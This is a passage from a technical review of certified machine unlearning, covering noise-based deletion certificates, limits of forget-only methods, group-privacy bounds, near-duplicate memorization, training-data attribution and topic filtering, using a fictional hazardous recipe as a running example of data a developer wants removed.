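*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise from the start of training. Each step follows the gradient, adds the noise and moves the weights back into a fixed range if they leave it. If training runs long enough, the distribution of possible models converges to a single one for each dataset, even when the loss has many local minima. After a deletion, the developer continues the same process on the updated data. The distribution then moves toward the one that retraining would produce, and the remaining privacy loss shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

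This proof requires a smooth loss and a condition on how quickly the noisy process settles. Its constants are unknown or very loose for non-convex problems, so Chien and colleagues ran their experiments on logistic regression. The developer must also have trained the model with noise, which excludes most existing models.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, drop both requirements. Imagine running their procedure twice, once from the original weights and once from weights retrained without the forget set. It first scales down any set of weights longer than a limit $C_0$, so the two starting points are at most 2$C_0$ apart. Both runs then take *T* steps on the retain set. Each step limits the length of the gradient to $C_1$ and adds fresh noise. The limit on the gradient keeps the runs from moving apart quickly, while the noise blurs the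 difference between them. With a learning rate γ and no regularization, a sufficient noise variance at each step is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2$$

The developer can then continue training without noise, because training on the retain set alone cannot bring back the influence of the deleted data. This certificate compares the released model with a retrained model put through the same noisy steps, not with a plain retrained model. Like a plain retrained model, the comparison model was never trained on the forget set, but the noise may have made it worse.

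In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then recovered and overtook retraining after about one pass through the data. The method saved a modest amount of computation, needing 23 passes instead of the 30 for retraining to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

Noise becomes a bigger problem as networks grow. It is added to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the limit on the gradient stays fixed. With other settings unchanged, going from 20,000 weights to a billion would make the noise about 220 times as large relative to that limit. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports the effect in ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier. Noisy fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 88%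 to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

They also argue that such a certificate cannot both preserve accuracy and save much time. The proof covers any two starting points within the limit, including random weights. If the procedure turns the original model into a good one in *T* steps, it must do nearly as well from random weights, so *T* steps would be enough to retrain from scratch. But an epsilon of 1 allows the failure rate from random weights to be 2.7 times as high, which may partly explain why Koloskova and colleagues measured any savings.

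Dolgova and Stich make two changes. They add noise to one block of weights at a time, which disturbs the network less at each step. They also replace the worst-case distance between the two starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. They made this estimate by training ten pairs of models, one model in each pair with the kind of data to be deleted and one without. The certificate therefore depends on the estimate being accurate, and a different kind of deletion may need a new estimate. The method suits a developer who expects many similar requests, but not one who wants to avoid retraining a very expensive model even once.

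### Deleting without the rest of the data

All the methods above use the retain set or information saved from training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has neither. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that a procedure given only the trained model and the forget set cannot always succeed.

A simple example is a learner that returns the smallest positive example as its cutoff. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 4 and 9, and another at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce a cutoff of 3. After the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. But the deletion procedure receives the same input in both cases, a cutoff of 3 and a request to delete the 3, so its output must have the same distribution for both datasets and cannot be close to both 4 and 8.

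The procedure could choose its answer at random. If 1,000 datasets collide in this way and each leads to a different answer, at least one correct answer gets a probability of 1/1,000 or less, while retraining gives it a probability near 1. Epsilon must then be at least about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier that depends only on the examples nearest its boundary, the retrained answers can be arbitrarily far apart. Radić and colleagues show that no finite epsilon then covers every dataset and request if the procedure must also leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete.

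Deletion can work if the model has kept enough information about its training data. For example, the cutoff learner might be trained on 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible positions. In Radić and colleagues' construction, the cutoff then holds about 10 bits of information about the dataset, but exactly deleting up to 100 examples requires about 1,000 bits. A single number from the original range cannot hold that many, so the developer would have to store additional information.

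The same is true of least-squares regression, even though the Newton update deletes examples from it exactly. Suppose a regularized model fits one weight per category, and the positive and negative labels in each category cancel out, so every weight is zero. Deleting one example should make its category's weight nonzero, with a size that depends on how many examples the category had. That number can't be recovered from the zero weights. The Newton update gets this information from the curvature of the loss on the remaining data.

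*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) cites a proof that exact deletion from linear classifiers can require storing the entire dataset. The paper proposes a weaker guarantee, against an attacker who sees only what the system has stored. Deletion then takes fewer resources, but the resulting model is compared with one trained on what is left of a chosen subset, which may have different abilities from one trained on the whole retain set.

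These results do not show that forget-only deletion fails for any particular language model. Large networks memorize much of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a deletion procedure could use that memorized data. But several popular unlearning methods for language models work only or mainly from the forget set, for instance by training the model to make the unwanted text less likely. Good results on a forgetting test are not evidence that such a method has reproduced the result of retraining.

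### Large language models

The table gives the largest or most demanding test reported for each main method.

| Method | Main conditions | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton update | Convex loss, training to the exact minimum | Linear classifier on frozen image features, one million photographs | Falls from 88.6% to 83.3% to allow over 10,000 deletions |
| Sharded retraining | Separate models from the start | Deep networks on ImageNet | Falls by 19.45 points, or about 2 if the models start from a pretrained network |
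| Langevin unlearning | Smooth loss, noise throughout training | Logistic regression | Comparable to retraining |
| Noisy fine-tuning | None on the loss | Whole network of 20,000 weights, or three new layers on a frozen ResNet-18 | With the frozen network, reaches 85% on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining |
| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning | Estimated distance to the retrained weights | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, image classifiers with millions of weights | 83.4% on CIFAR-10 after deleting one category, against 86.1% for retraining |

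Of these models, the closest to a language model is Guo and colleagues' film review classifier, which puts a linear model on top of features from RoBERTa, a language model trained on public text. Deleting a review from the linear model takes 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds to retrain it. But RoBERTa stays frozen, and the certificate does not cover RoBERTa's training text. If a model learned a dangerous recipe in pretraining, certified deletion from a layer added later would not remove it.

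The definition also permits worthless certificates. Radić and colleagues point out that a procedure meets the definition if it ignores its input and always returns the same distribution of models. A developer could therefore replace any language model with random weights and claim an epsilon of 0. A non-trivial certificate should have a small epsilon and delta, and the deletion procedure should leave a model that still works while using less computation than retraining.

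No large language model appears to have had a deletion certificate of that kind by late 2026. Radić and colleagues find that a range of unlearning methods for language models aim at empirical measures of forgetting, not at indistinguishability from retraining. In October 2026, Benarroch and colleagues still regarded certificates tailored to individual examples as an open problem for deep networks. This doesn't prove that nobody has managed it, but existing methods are unlikely to scale because noise grows with the number of weights. Training with differential privacy partly avoids the problem, because deleting a single record then requires no change to the model, but the guarantee weakens as more records are deleted.

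The remaining option is to train a model from the start on data without the hazardous documents. Such a *filtered model* satisfies the definition for those documents with epsilon and delta both 0. Bourtoule and colleagues accordingly describe retraining from scratch as itself a certificate for the data owner.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability because the relevant data was deleted is strongest for filtered models, since they are the retrained reference that procedures that use less compute try to match. A noisier procedure might produce a model that lacks a dangerous ability the filtered model has, but the noise would have removed that ability and could have damaged harmless ones in the same way.

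## How duplicates and large deletions weaken the guarantee

Suppose a recipe appears 50 times in a training set and a developer wants to remove its influence. A certificate designed for one record still gives a bound for all 50 copies, but a much looser one. A certificate designed for 50 records at once can keep the bound tight, but the developer may have to add so much noise that the model becomes inaccurate. If the developer finds and deletes only 30 of the copies, the certificate doesn't cover the influence of the other 20.

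### Stretching a one-record guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of trained models can change when one record leaves the training data. To extend that limit to *k* copies, imagine removing them one at a time. Let $D_0$ be the full dataset, $D_1$ the dataset with one copy gone, and so on down to $D_k$, which has none. Write $P_i$ for the probability that training on $D_i$ produces a model in some set *T*. Each dataset differs from the next by one record, so

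$$P_0 \le e^{\varepsilon} P_1 + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} P_2 + \delta$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

$$P_0 \le e^{2\varepsilon} P_2 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

and after *k* steps

$$P_0 \le e^{k\varepsilon} P_k + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

Under this rule, called *group privacy*, epsilon becomes *k* times as large. Delta grows by more than a factor of *k*, because each step also multiplies the delta from the steps after it by $e^{\varepsilon}$. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) prove the same formula for *k* deletion requests in a row. Their proof covers methods that store nothing about the training data except the model and leave the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete.

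With an epsilon of 0.1, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.1. For 50 copies of that record, epsilon is 5 and the factor is about 148. The last column of the table gives the highest pass rate on a capability test that the bound allows, ignoring delta, if the retrained reference passes with probability 0.001.

| Copies | Epsilon | Allowed probability ratio | Delta multiplied by | Released model passes with probability at most |
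|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 16 | 0.0027 |
| 40 | 4 | 55 | 510 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 1,400 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 209,000 | 0.99995 |

If delta is 0.00001 for one record, it is about 0.014 for 50 copies. For 100 copies it is more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing.

Much of the growth in delta comes from the chaining argument, not the copies. Huang and Canonne use a version of differential privacy suited to Gaussian noise, which describes the privacy loss with a single number that grows with the square of *k*. For 50 copies, that number converts back to an epsilon of about 5.5 with delta still at 0.00001. Delta is far smaller than under the chaining argument, but epsilon is no smaller.

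A developer can plan for a group of deletions by making the one-record guarantee stricter, but this lowers accuracy. Guo and colleagues wanted a network that reads house numbers to support ten deletions, so they trained it with a tenth of their target epsilon. With a target of about 0.1, the network classified only 22.7% of the digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when they used a private network only to extract features and added a linear layer on top, from which they could delete examples directly.

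These are all worst-case limits. A loose bound weakens the proof, but the model may still be very close to the reference.

### Deletion capacity

A developer can instead fix epsilon and delta for the whole forget set and ask how large that set can be. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari et al., 2021) defines the *deletion capacity* as the largest number of records that a method can delete under the certificate while keeping the model's expected error on new cases within a margin α of the best possible. The definition assumes the least favorable choice of records to delete.

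If the developer relies on differential privacy alone, this capacity shrinks as models grow. For a loss with a single, clearly curved lowest point, Huang and Canonne show that the capacity is, up to a constant factor,

$$m \approx \frac{n\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)}}$$

where *n* is the number of training records and *d* the number of weights. They also prove that no method can do better in general unless it stores extra information about the training data. For convex losses without that clear curvature, α replaces its square root and the capacity is smaller still.

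With a million records, an epsilon of 1, a delta of one in a million and an error margin of 0.01, a model with 10,000 weights could delete about 270 records, ignoring the constant. On the same assumptions, a model with a billion weights could not delete even one record, because its limit is 0.85.

Storing extra information helps. Sekhari and colleagues give an algorithm for convex losses whose capacity falls only with the fourth root of *d*. For a billion weights, the fourth root is about 178, while the square root is about 31,600. This fits with Radić and colleagues' result that deletion may need information that ordinary training discards. Huang and Canonne still prefer methods that store nothing, because a breach could expose what the developer has kept.

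Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, removed the dependence on model size for losses with a single lowest point. Their method continues training the model on the retain set until it is very near the new lowest point, then adds a little noise. Retraining from scratch would end near the same point, so the noise only has to hide a small remaining error, however many records the developer deleted. The capacity is about $n\sqrt{\alpha}$, or 100,000 records in the example above, for a model of any size.

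That result assumes that the deleted records resemble the rest of the data. Allouah and colleagues prove that a single sufficiently unusual record can move the lowest point so far that deleting it takes longer than retraining. To prevent this, they ignore the largest and smallest gradients for each weight during training, so that no outlier can move the model far. In a test on 1,000 synthetic examples, deletion without this precaution could take ten times as long. Recipes for a rare compound might well count as unusual in a general corpus, so the assumption may not hold for hazardous documents.

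None of these capacities applies to a large language model, whose loss has many low points, but they do show that a large forget set doesn't always rule out a certificate. The number of deletions mostly affects computing time if a method can find the same endpoint as retraining, but accuracy suffers if the method has to cover the difference with noise.

### How the error adds up

The Newton update, which corrects a linear model in one step, falls between these two cases. Guo and colleagues prove that if one deletion leaves a gradient of length at most *r*, *k* deletions in a row leave one of length at most *kr*. With the same training noise, epsilon therefore also grows in proportion to *k*. Delta stays fixed because the noise hides the accumulated error all at once.

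Deleting the records as a single batch is faster but has a worse guarantee. The method then calculates the curvature of the loss only once, and the bound on the leftover gradient grows with the square of the batch size:

$$\frac{4\gamma m^2 C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-m)}$$

Deleting 40 documents one by one gives a bound about 40 times as large as the one-record bound, while deleting them together gives one about 1,600 times as large.

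Real deletions were much less damaging than the worst case. Guo and colleagues also derived a bound that depends on the actual data, and tested it on a model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s. This bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound and grew roughly linearly, whether examples were deleted one at a time or in batches of ten. The true leftover gradient was smaller still. A developer who tracks the data-dependent bound can therefore make many more deletions before retraining.

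### Why identical copies are the hard case

Two groups of 50 records can need very different amounts of noise. Benarroch and colleagues, who adjust the noise to the record being deleted, extend their method to groups in an appendix. At each training step *t*, they add up the gradients of all the records in the forget set *F* and measure the length of the total:

$$\Delta_{F,t} = \eta\,\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in F} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i) \Big\rVert$$

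Here η is the step size and $\theta_t$ are the model's weights at that step. The noise needed is proportional to a weighted sum of these lengths over training.

Suppose each of 50 records has a gradient of length 1. If the records are identical, their gradients point the same way and the sum has length 50. If the gradients are at right angles to each other, the sum has length √50, or about 7. If they come in opposite pairs, they cancel and the group needs no noise. Adding the individual lengths always gives a valid certificate, but it treats every group as if it consisted of duplicates. The more precise calculation, which uses the length of the sum, brings no improvement for exact duplicates.

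When training involves no randomness, the sharper calculation also requires the developer to know the group beforehand and keep a running total for it, which is practical for, say, all the records of one patient. For an unanticipated group, the developer has to use the sum of the individual values instead. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) is an exception when the developer trains with noise, because the developer can then compute the group's bound from the data at the time of the request.

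Measuring records one at a time can make a duplicated record look easy to delete. Once a model has fitted 50 copies of a passage well, its error on that passage is small, and so is the gradient from each copy. Deleting one copy then needs very little noise, but it removes little of what the model learned from the passage, because the model learned the same thing from the other 49.

For neural networks, the available group bounds don't yet match what happens in practice. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) scored each training image based on the size of its gradients during training. They built forget sets of 1,000 images with different average scores and tried to unlearn each set by further training on the remaining images. For sets with higher averages, the model took longer to come within 5% of a retrained model on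 several tests of forgetting.

A proof supports the scores for single images under noisy training. For whole sets, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tried an existing group bound, but it failed to distinguish forget sets that they knew took different amounts of work to unlearn. They concluded that the bound was probably too loose and that a tight group analysis remains an open problem. The average score helps predict how long unlearning will take, but it does not certify that a set of 1,000 images has been unlearned.

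### When the deletion misses some copies

If the developer in the running example deletes only the 40 flagged documents, the retrained reference model can still learn the recipe from the 60 unflagged paraphrases. A perfect certificate guarantees only that the released model matches this reference, so the released model can know the recipe too.

The effect of leftover documents depends partly on how closely they resemble the deleted ones. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured this for altered copies of short passages. They generated passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and inserted some of them into public-domain books, each once in its original form and nine times with changes. They trained existing language models further on the books and tested how well a membership inference attack could identify the passages the models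 had seen. They then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

The table shows the results, mostly for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The last column applies them to 60 leftover documents, assuming the effect is additive.

| Type of altered copy | Worth in exact copies | 60 of them are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.83 | 50 |
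| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model | 36 to 39 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the model | 8 to 11 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 20 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 13 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 8 |

If the 60 unflagged documents were light edits of the 40 flagged ones, deleting the flagged ones would leave almost as much repetition as it removed. This estimate is rough because the experiments used ten copies, not 60, and one was always the unaltered original, which a deletion would have removed. The models were also small by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might respond more to meaning.

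Paraphrases count for less in the table because these models mostly memorized particular strings of tokens. Paraphrases that share more wording with the original count for more. A copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random still counts for 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements often ruin the meaning.

The low figures for paraphrases are not reassuring, because the attack tests whether a model recognizes one specific wording. That suits a copyrighted paragraph or a patient's record, but someone trying to make the compound can use the recipe in any wording. A paraphrase that doesn't help the model remember the original sentences may still teach it the whole procedure, and so may a document that doesn't resemble the original at all.

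### Why deduplication does not solve the problem

Developers routinely remove duplicates before training, but many altered copies can remain. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already discarded documents that were too similar to others. They took 100 passages that each still appeared about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the dataset for altered versions. Scaling up from that sample, they estimated that each passage had, on average, about 3,000 additional near-copies with roughly 10% of the tokens edited, and over 20,000 with up to half edited.

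These passages were unusually repetitive, so the numbers don't apply to typical text. Heavily repeated passages aren't rare, though, since more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama appear at least 1,000 times. Some near-copies come from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow the same template and differ mainly in the name and a few facts.

Comparing whole documents misses a passage that recurs inside otherwise different documents, so some developers also delete any string of 50 or more tokens that appears twice. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier study of deliberately planted text, found that four evenly spaced token changes in a 100-token passage are enough to get past this filter, because they leave no unchanged run of 50 tokens. Four changes at random positions barely reduced memorization. The score of the attack used to measure it fell from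 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing.

Removing repeated 50-token strings from SlimPajama would leave an average of 2,500 near-copies per passage within an edit distance of 20 tokens, and 6,000 within 30. Removing repeated 20-token strings would catch more of them, but it would also cut useful text out of many documents and still leave thousands of the more heavily edited copies.

Deduplication does reduce memorization. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that, among sequences that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, a model trained without exact duplicates had memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for a model trained with them. Deduplication didn't help with sequences that originally appeared more than about 100 times. The paper suggests that this is because no filter fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text can catch every variant, and the later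 work on near-copies supports this explanation.

The same filters would work poorly for completing a forget set. A developer who searched the corpus for 50-token strings that appear in the 40 flagged documents would find exact copies and some light edits, but probably few of the 60 paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning has to act on groups of related passages instead of isolated ones.

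Finding the whole group repairs coverage but makes it harder to prove that the resulting model matches a retrained one. If the developer finds all 60 paraphrases, the forget set grows from 40 documents to 100. Under differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1 per document, the allowed probability ratio rises from 55 to about 22,000. With one-by-one Newton updates on a linear model, the bound on the leftover error becomes 2.5 times as large. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem because epsilon is 0 for a forget set of any size.

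## Finding every document that teaches a capability

The coverage premise requires the forget set to contain every document that teaches the capability. To assemble that set, a developer has to know what makes a document responsible for a capability, and the usual measures of responsibility can produce very different results.

### Three measures of responsibility

Let *v*(*S*) be the probability that a model trained on the dataset *S* passes a test of the capability. The *leave-one-out influence* of a document *i* is the drop in that probability when the developer removes only *i* and retrains:

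$$v(D) - v(D \setminus i)$$

Suppose ten documents state a recipe and a model can learn it from any one of them. If the developer removes a single document, the model still learns the recipe from the other nine, so each document's influence score is zero, even though removing all ten would eliminate the capability.

A *Shapley share*, a measure from game theory, instead credits each document with the average rise in *v* when it is added to the training set, if the documents are added one at a time in a random order. In the example, whichever document comes first gets all the credit, so each has a share of 0.1.

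One can also look at groups of documents. A group is a *sufficient set* if a model learns the capability by training on it together with the corpus's irrelevant documents. The set is minimal if removing any document makes it insufficient. The table compares the three measures for ten documents.

| How the ten documents teach the recipe | Leave-one-out influence of each | Shapley share of each | Minimal sufficient sets | Fewest deletions that work |
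|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0.1 | 10 single documents | 10 |
| Five give the first half, five give the second | 0 | 0.1 | 25 pairs | 5 |
| All ten are needed | 1 | 0.1 | 1 group of ten | 1 |

The Shapley shares are the same in every row, so the developer cannot use them to decide whether to delete one document or ten. Which deletions work depends only on the sufficient sets. When any one document is enough to teach the capability, deleting nine of the ten removes 90% of the credit but leaves the capability intact.

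### Breaking every sufficient set

The capability disappears only if the retain set contains no sufficient set, so the forget set must include at least one document from every sufficient set. Computer scientists call such a collection a *hitting set*. This description simplifies by treating the capability as all or nothing and assuming that extra documents never destroy it, but it can still represent gradual learning. If an AI model needs any 20 of 100 similar documents to learn a recipe, the developer has to delete at least 81.

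In the running example of the fictional compound, suppose each of the 100 documents that state the recipe is enough to teach the capability by itself. The developer must then delete all 100. Some combinations of the 900 ordinary chemistry texts may also be enough, such as one text that describes a reaction and another that explains how to purify the product. The developer only needs to delete one text from that pair, and would probably prefer to delete the more obscure one.

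Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. But the developer can settle for a larger set than necessary, for instance by repeatedly deleting the document that appears in the most unbroken sets.

A more serious problem is that the developer doesn't have a list of the sufficient sets. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and testing one pair directly means training a model, probably several times because training involves chance. The list may also differ between models, since a model that learns better may need fewer documents.

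### Estimating influence without retraining

*Influence functions* estimate the leave-one-out effect from a model that is already trained. Let *L*(*d*) be the model's error on a training document *d*, and *L*(*q*) its error on a query *q*, such as a question about the recipe. The score is

$$\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

The gradient on the right describes how training on *d* pushes the weights. The inverse of the curvature matrix *H* converts that push into an estimated movement, as it does in the Newton update for linear models. The gradient on the left gives the effect of that movement on the answer. *H* is far too large to compute for a language model, so in 2023 Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately. They also scored individual tokens and found that influence can vary widely within a single document.

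Researchers usually test such estimates by retraining models on many random subsets of the data and calculating the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A correlation of 1 means that the method put the subsets in exactly the right order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) explains that this test requires too many retraining runs to be used on anything but small models. Randomness in training also obscures the results. For a small image classifier, it caused 3.4 times as much variance in the outputs as the choice of subset did. The effect of removing one example is even harder to detect. In an experiment on a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a correlation near zero unless one averages over very many training runs.

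The most accurate method so far avoids this noise by fixing the random choices in training. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) work backward through every training step to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's weight would affect the final output. When they removed a random 1% of the data and retrained, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. But each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the method is less accurate for larger removals, such as 20%.

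Methods that handle much larger models are less accurate. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients enough to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. Checking those results by retraining would have taken too much compute. They instead tested the method on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, by removing 50 examples one at a time, with 50 pairs of training runs for each. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was about 0.40. They leave pretraining data, where a model would most likely learn a recipe, to future work.

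Even a near-perfect correlation on random subsets is little evidence that a method can detect redundant documents. If ten documents are each enough to teach the capability, removing a random 1% of the corpus has about a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of removing all ten, and removing a random half has about a one in a thousand chance. A method could therefore give all ten a score of zero and still do extremely well on this test.

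### Tests on groups and repeated facts

The standard way to score a group is to add up its members' individual scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) tested this on 1,700 groups per dataset, many of which shared a source or feature. The estimates correlated with the actual effects of removing the groups but tended to be too small. We would expect such underestimates if several examples can each teach the model the same thing.

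Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in the group:

$$\sum_{i \in S} I(i) + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} \kappa(i,j)$$

Here *I*(*i*) is the estimated effect of removing example *i* alone, *N* is the size of the training set, and κ is large and positive when two examples affect the output in similar ways. For similar examples, the second sum grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Heo and colleagues built groups of similar examples and retrained six small models, the largest an image classifier, without each group. The formula predicted the effects of removal better than the simple sum in all six settings, raising the correlation by as much as 0.67.

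For language models, the search is much harder when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. They measured what share of a fact's *N* documents appeared among a method's *N* top-ranked results. With one document per fact, TRAK, a popular method, found about 90%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, while the share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

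Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods score text. A document's score averages over all its tokens, but only a few tokens may carry the fact. The standard gradient for a token also includes a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. Once the model has learned to predict a crucial token with 99% probability, this factor shrinks the token's gradient 100-fold. Dropping the factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On the simpler of two tasks, three methods then found almost every document.

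Ordinary keyword search also did well, because each invented function had a unique name. It would lose most of that advantage on paraphrases of a recipe that don't name the compound. On an existing benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The largest drop in factual accuracy was 46% with the improved version of EK-FAC and 30% with the original.

None of these experiments identified all the data behind a general capability and then removed it. Yu and colleagues came closest, using invented sorting rules that the model had to apply to new objects. Most methods were worse at tracing these rules than simple facts. Heo and colleagues studied broader skills, but by adding data. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model for particular tasks on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. Choosing examples by their individual influence gave 19% on a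 test of school mathematics, worse than the 47% from random selection, while accounting for overlap between examples gave 53%. This is good evidence that individual scores are unreliable when examples overlap, but it doesn't show whether the unselected examples could have taught the same skill.

Attribution also has to start from a particular output, but a capability can produce endless outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that open-ended text may combine features that don't correspond to any single training example, so there is no practical ground truth for checking the results.

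### Flagging documents by topic

Developers who want to remove hazardous data mostly search by topic instead of influence. They train a classifier on labeled examples, run it over the corpus, and remove whatever scores above a threshold. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) did this for medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines *recall*, the share of relevant documents the classifier finds, with *precision*, the share of flagged documents that are relevant.

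A score like that can still leave a difficult choice when the target is rare. Suppose a classifier finds 94% of recipe documents and wrongly flags 6% of everything else. In the running example, it would find 94 of the 100 recipe documents and flag about 60,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missing six but flag even more harmless documents. The six that remain are enough to teach the recipe if a model needs only one of them, but not if it needs 20.

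Rathi and Radford tested this trade-off by removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. More aggressive filters suppressed medical knowledge more, but also made the models worse at everything else. Larger models declined less on the harmless subjects because they could learn them from the remaining tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their token classifier already disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels.

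Even a classifier with better recall would miss some documents, because it looks for documents *about* a subject, and some documents teach a subject without being about it. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from short French phrases in its English training documents. A topic filter would probably have labeled those documents as English prose on other subjects. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier could miss highly influential tokens in this way.

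The labels also came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. A developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to do the labeling. Filtering greatly reduced medical ability in the experiments despite these errors, so imperfect coverage can be useful, but it falls short of what the premise requires. Recall for medicine is also a poor guide to recall for weapons, where the relevant documents may be rarer and more deliberately disguised.

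### When the developer finds only part of the data

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer knows about only some of the harmful training data. The researchers added a small white mark to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave all 500 the same label. A classifier trained on these images tended to assign that label to any image with the mark, a hidden behavior known as a backdoor. The researchers then assumed that the developer had found a random fraction of the altered images.

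Retraining without the identified images didn't help until the developer had found more than about 80% of the poisoned ones. A hundred leftover poisoned images, 0.2% of the training set, were enough to preserve the backdoor. Similarly, if any 20 of 100 documents can teach a recipe, the first 80 deletions accomplish nothing. But not every effect has such a threshold. When Goel and colleagues instead swapped the labels on half the cat and dog images, retraining helped more as more of the bad labels were found.

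One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the altered images. It looks for weights that matter much more to the identified images than to the rest of the data and shrinks them. However, it cut accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points, and it failed completely on the swapped cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights stood out sharply for the backdoor, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread more evenly across the network.

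The method worked on the backdoor because it did not reproduce the retrained model, which still had the backdoor. A tightly certified procedure would have had to keep it. With an incomplete forget set, a developer may have to choose between a certificate and a model without the unwanted behavior. It is unclear whether dampening would work on a hazardous capability. These experiments involved only image classifiers, and an ability that combines many pieces of knowledge seems more likely to be spread across the model, like the confusion between cats and dogs.

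A developer might use the identified examples to train a detector to find the rest. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the known sample is small and the harmful data are hard to recognize.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor first needs a written definition of what the forget set should contain. Yoon and colleagues note that a request to forget Stephen King might cover his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. A forget set that is complete under one of these readings can be badly incomplete under another.

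An auditor who has a definition and access to the corpus could read a random sample of the retain set. Goel and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample to find representative bad examples, and such a sample can also give a statistical limit on how many remain. Sampling works poorly for rare documents. If 60 paraphrases of the recipe are left among a million documents, a sample of 10,000 has a 55% chance of containing none. The auditor would have to read about 49,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 259,000 if only ten paraphrases were left.

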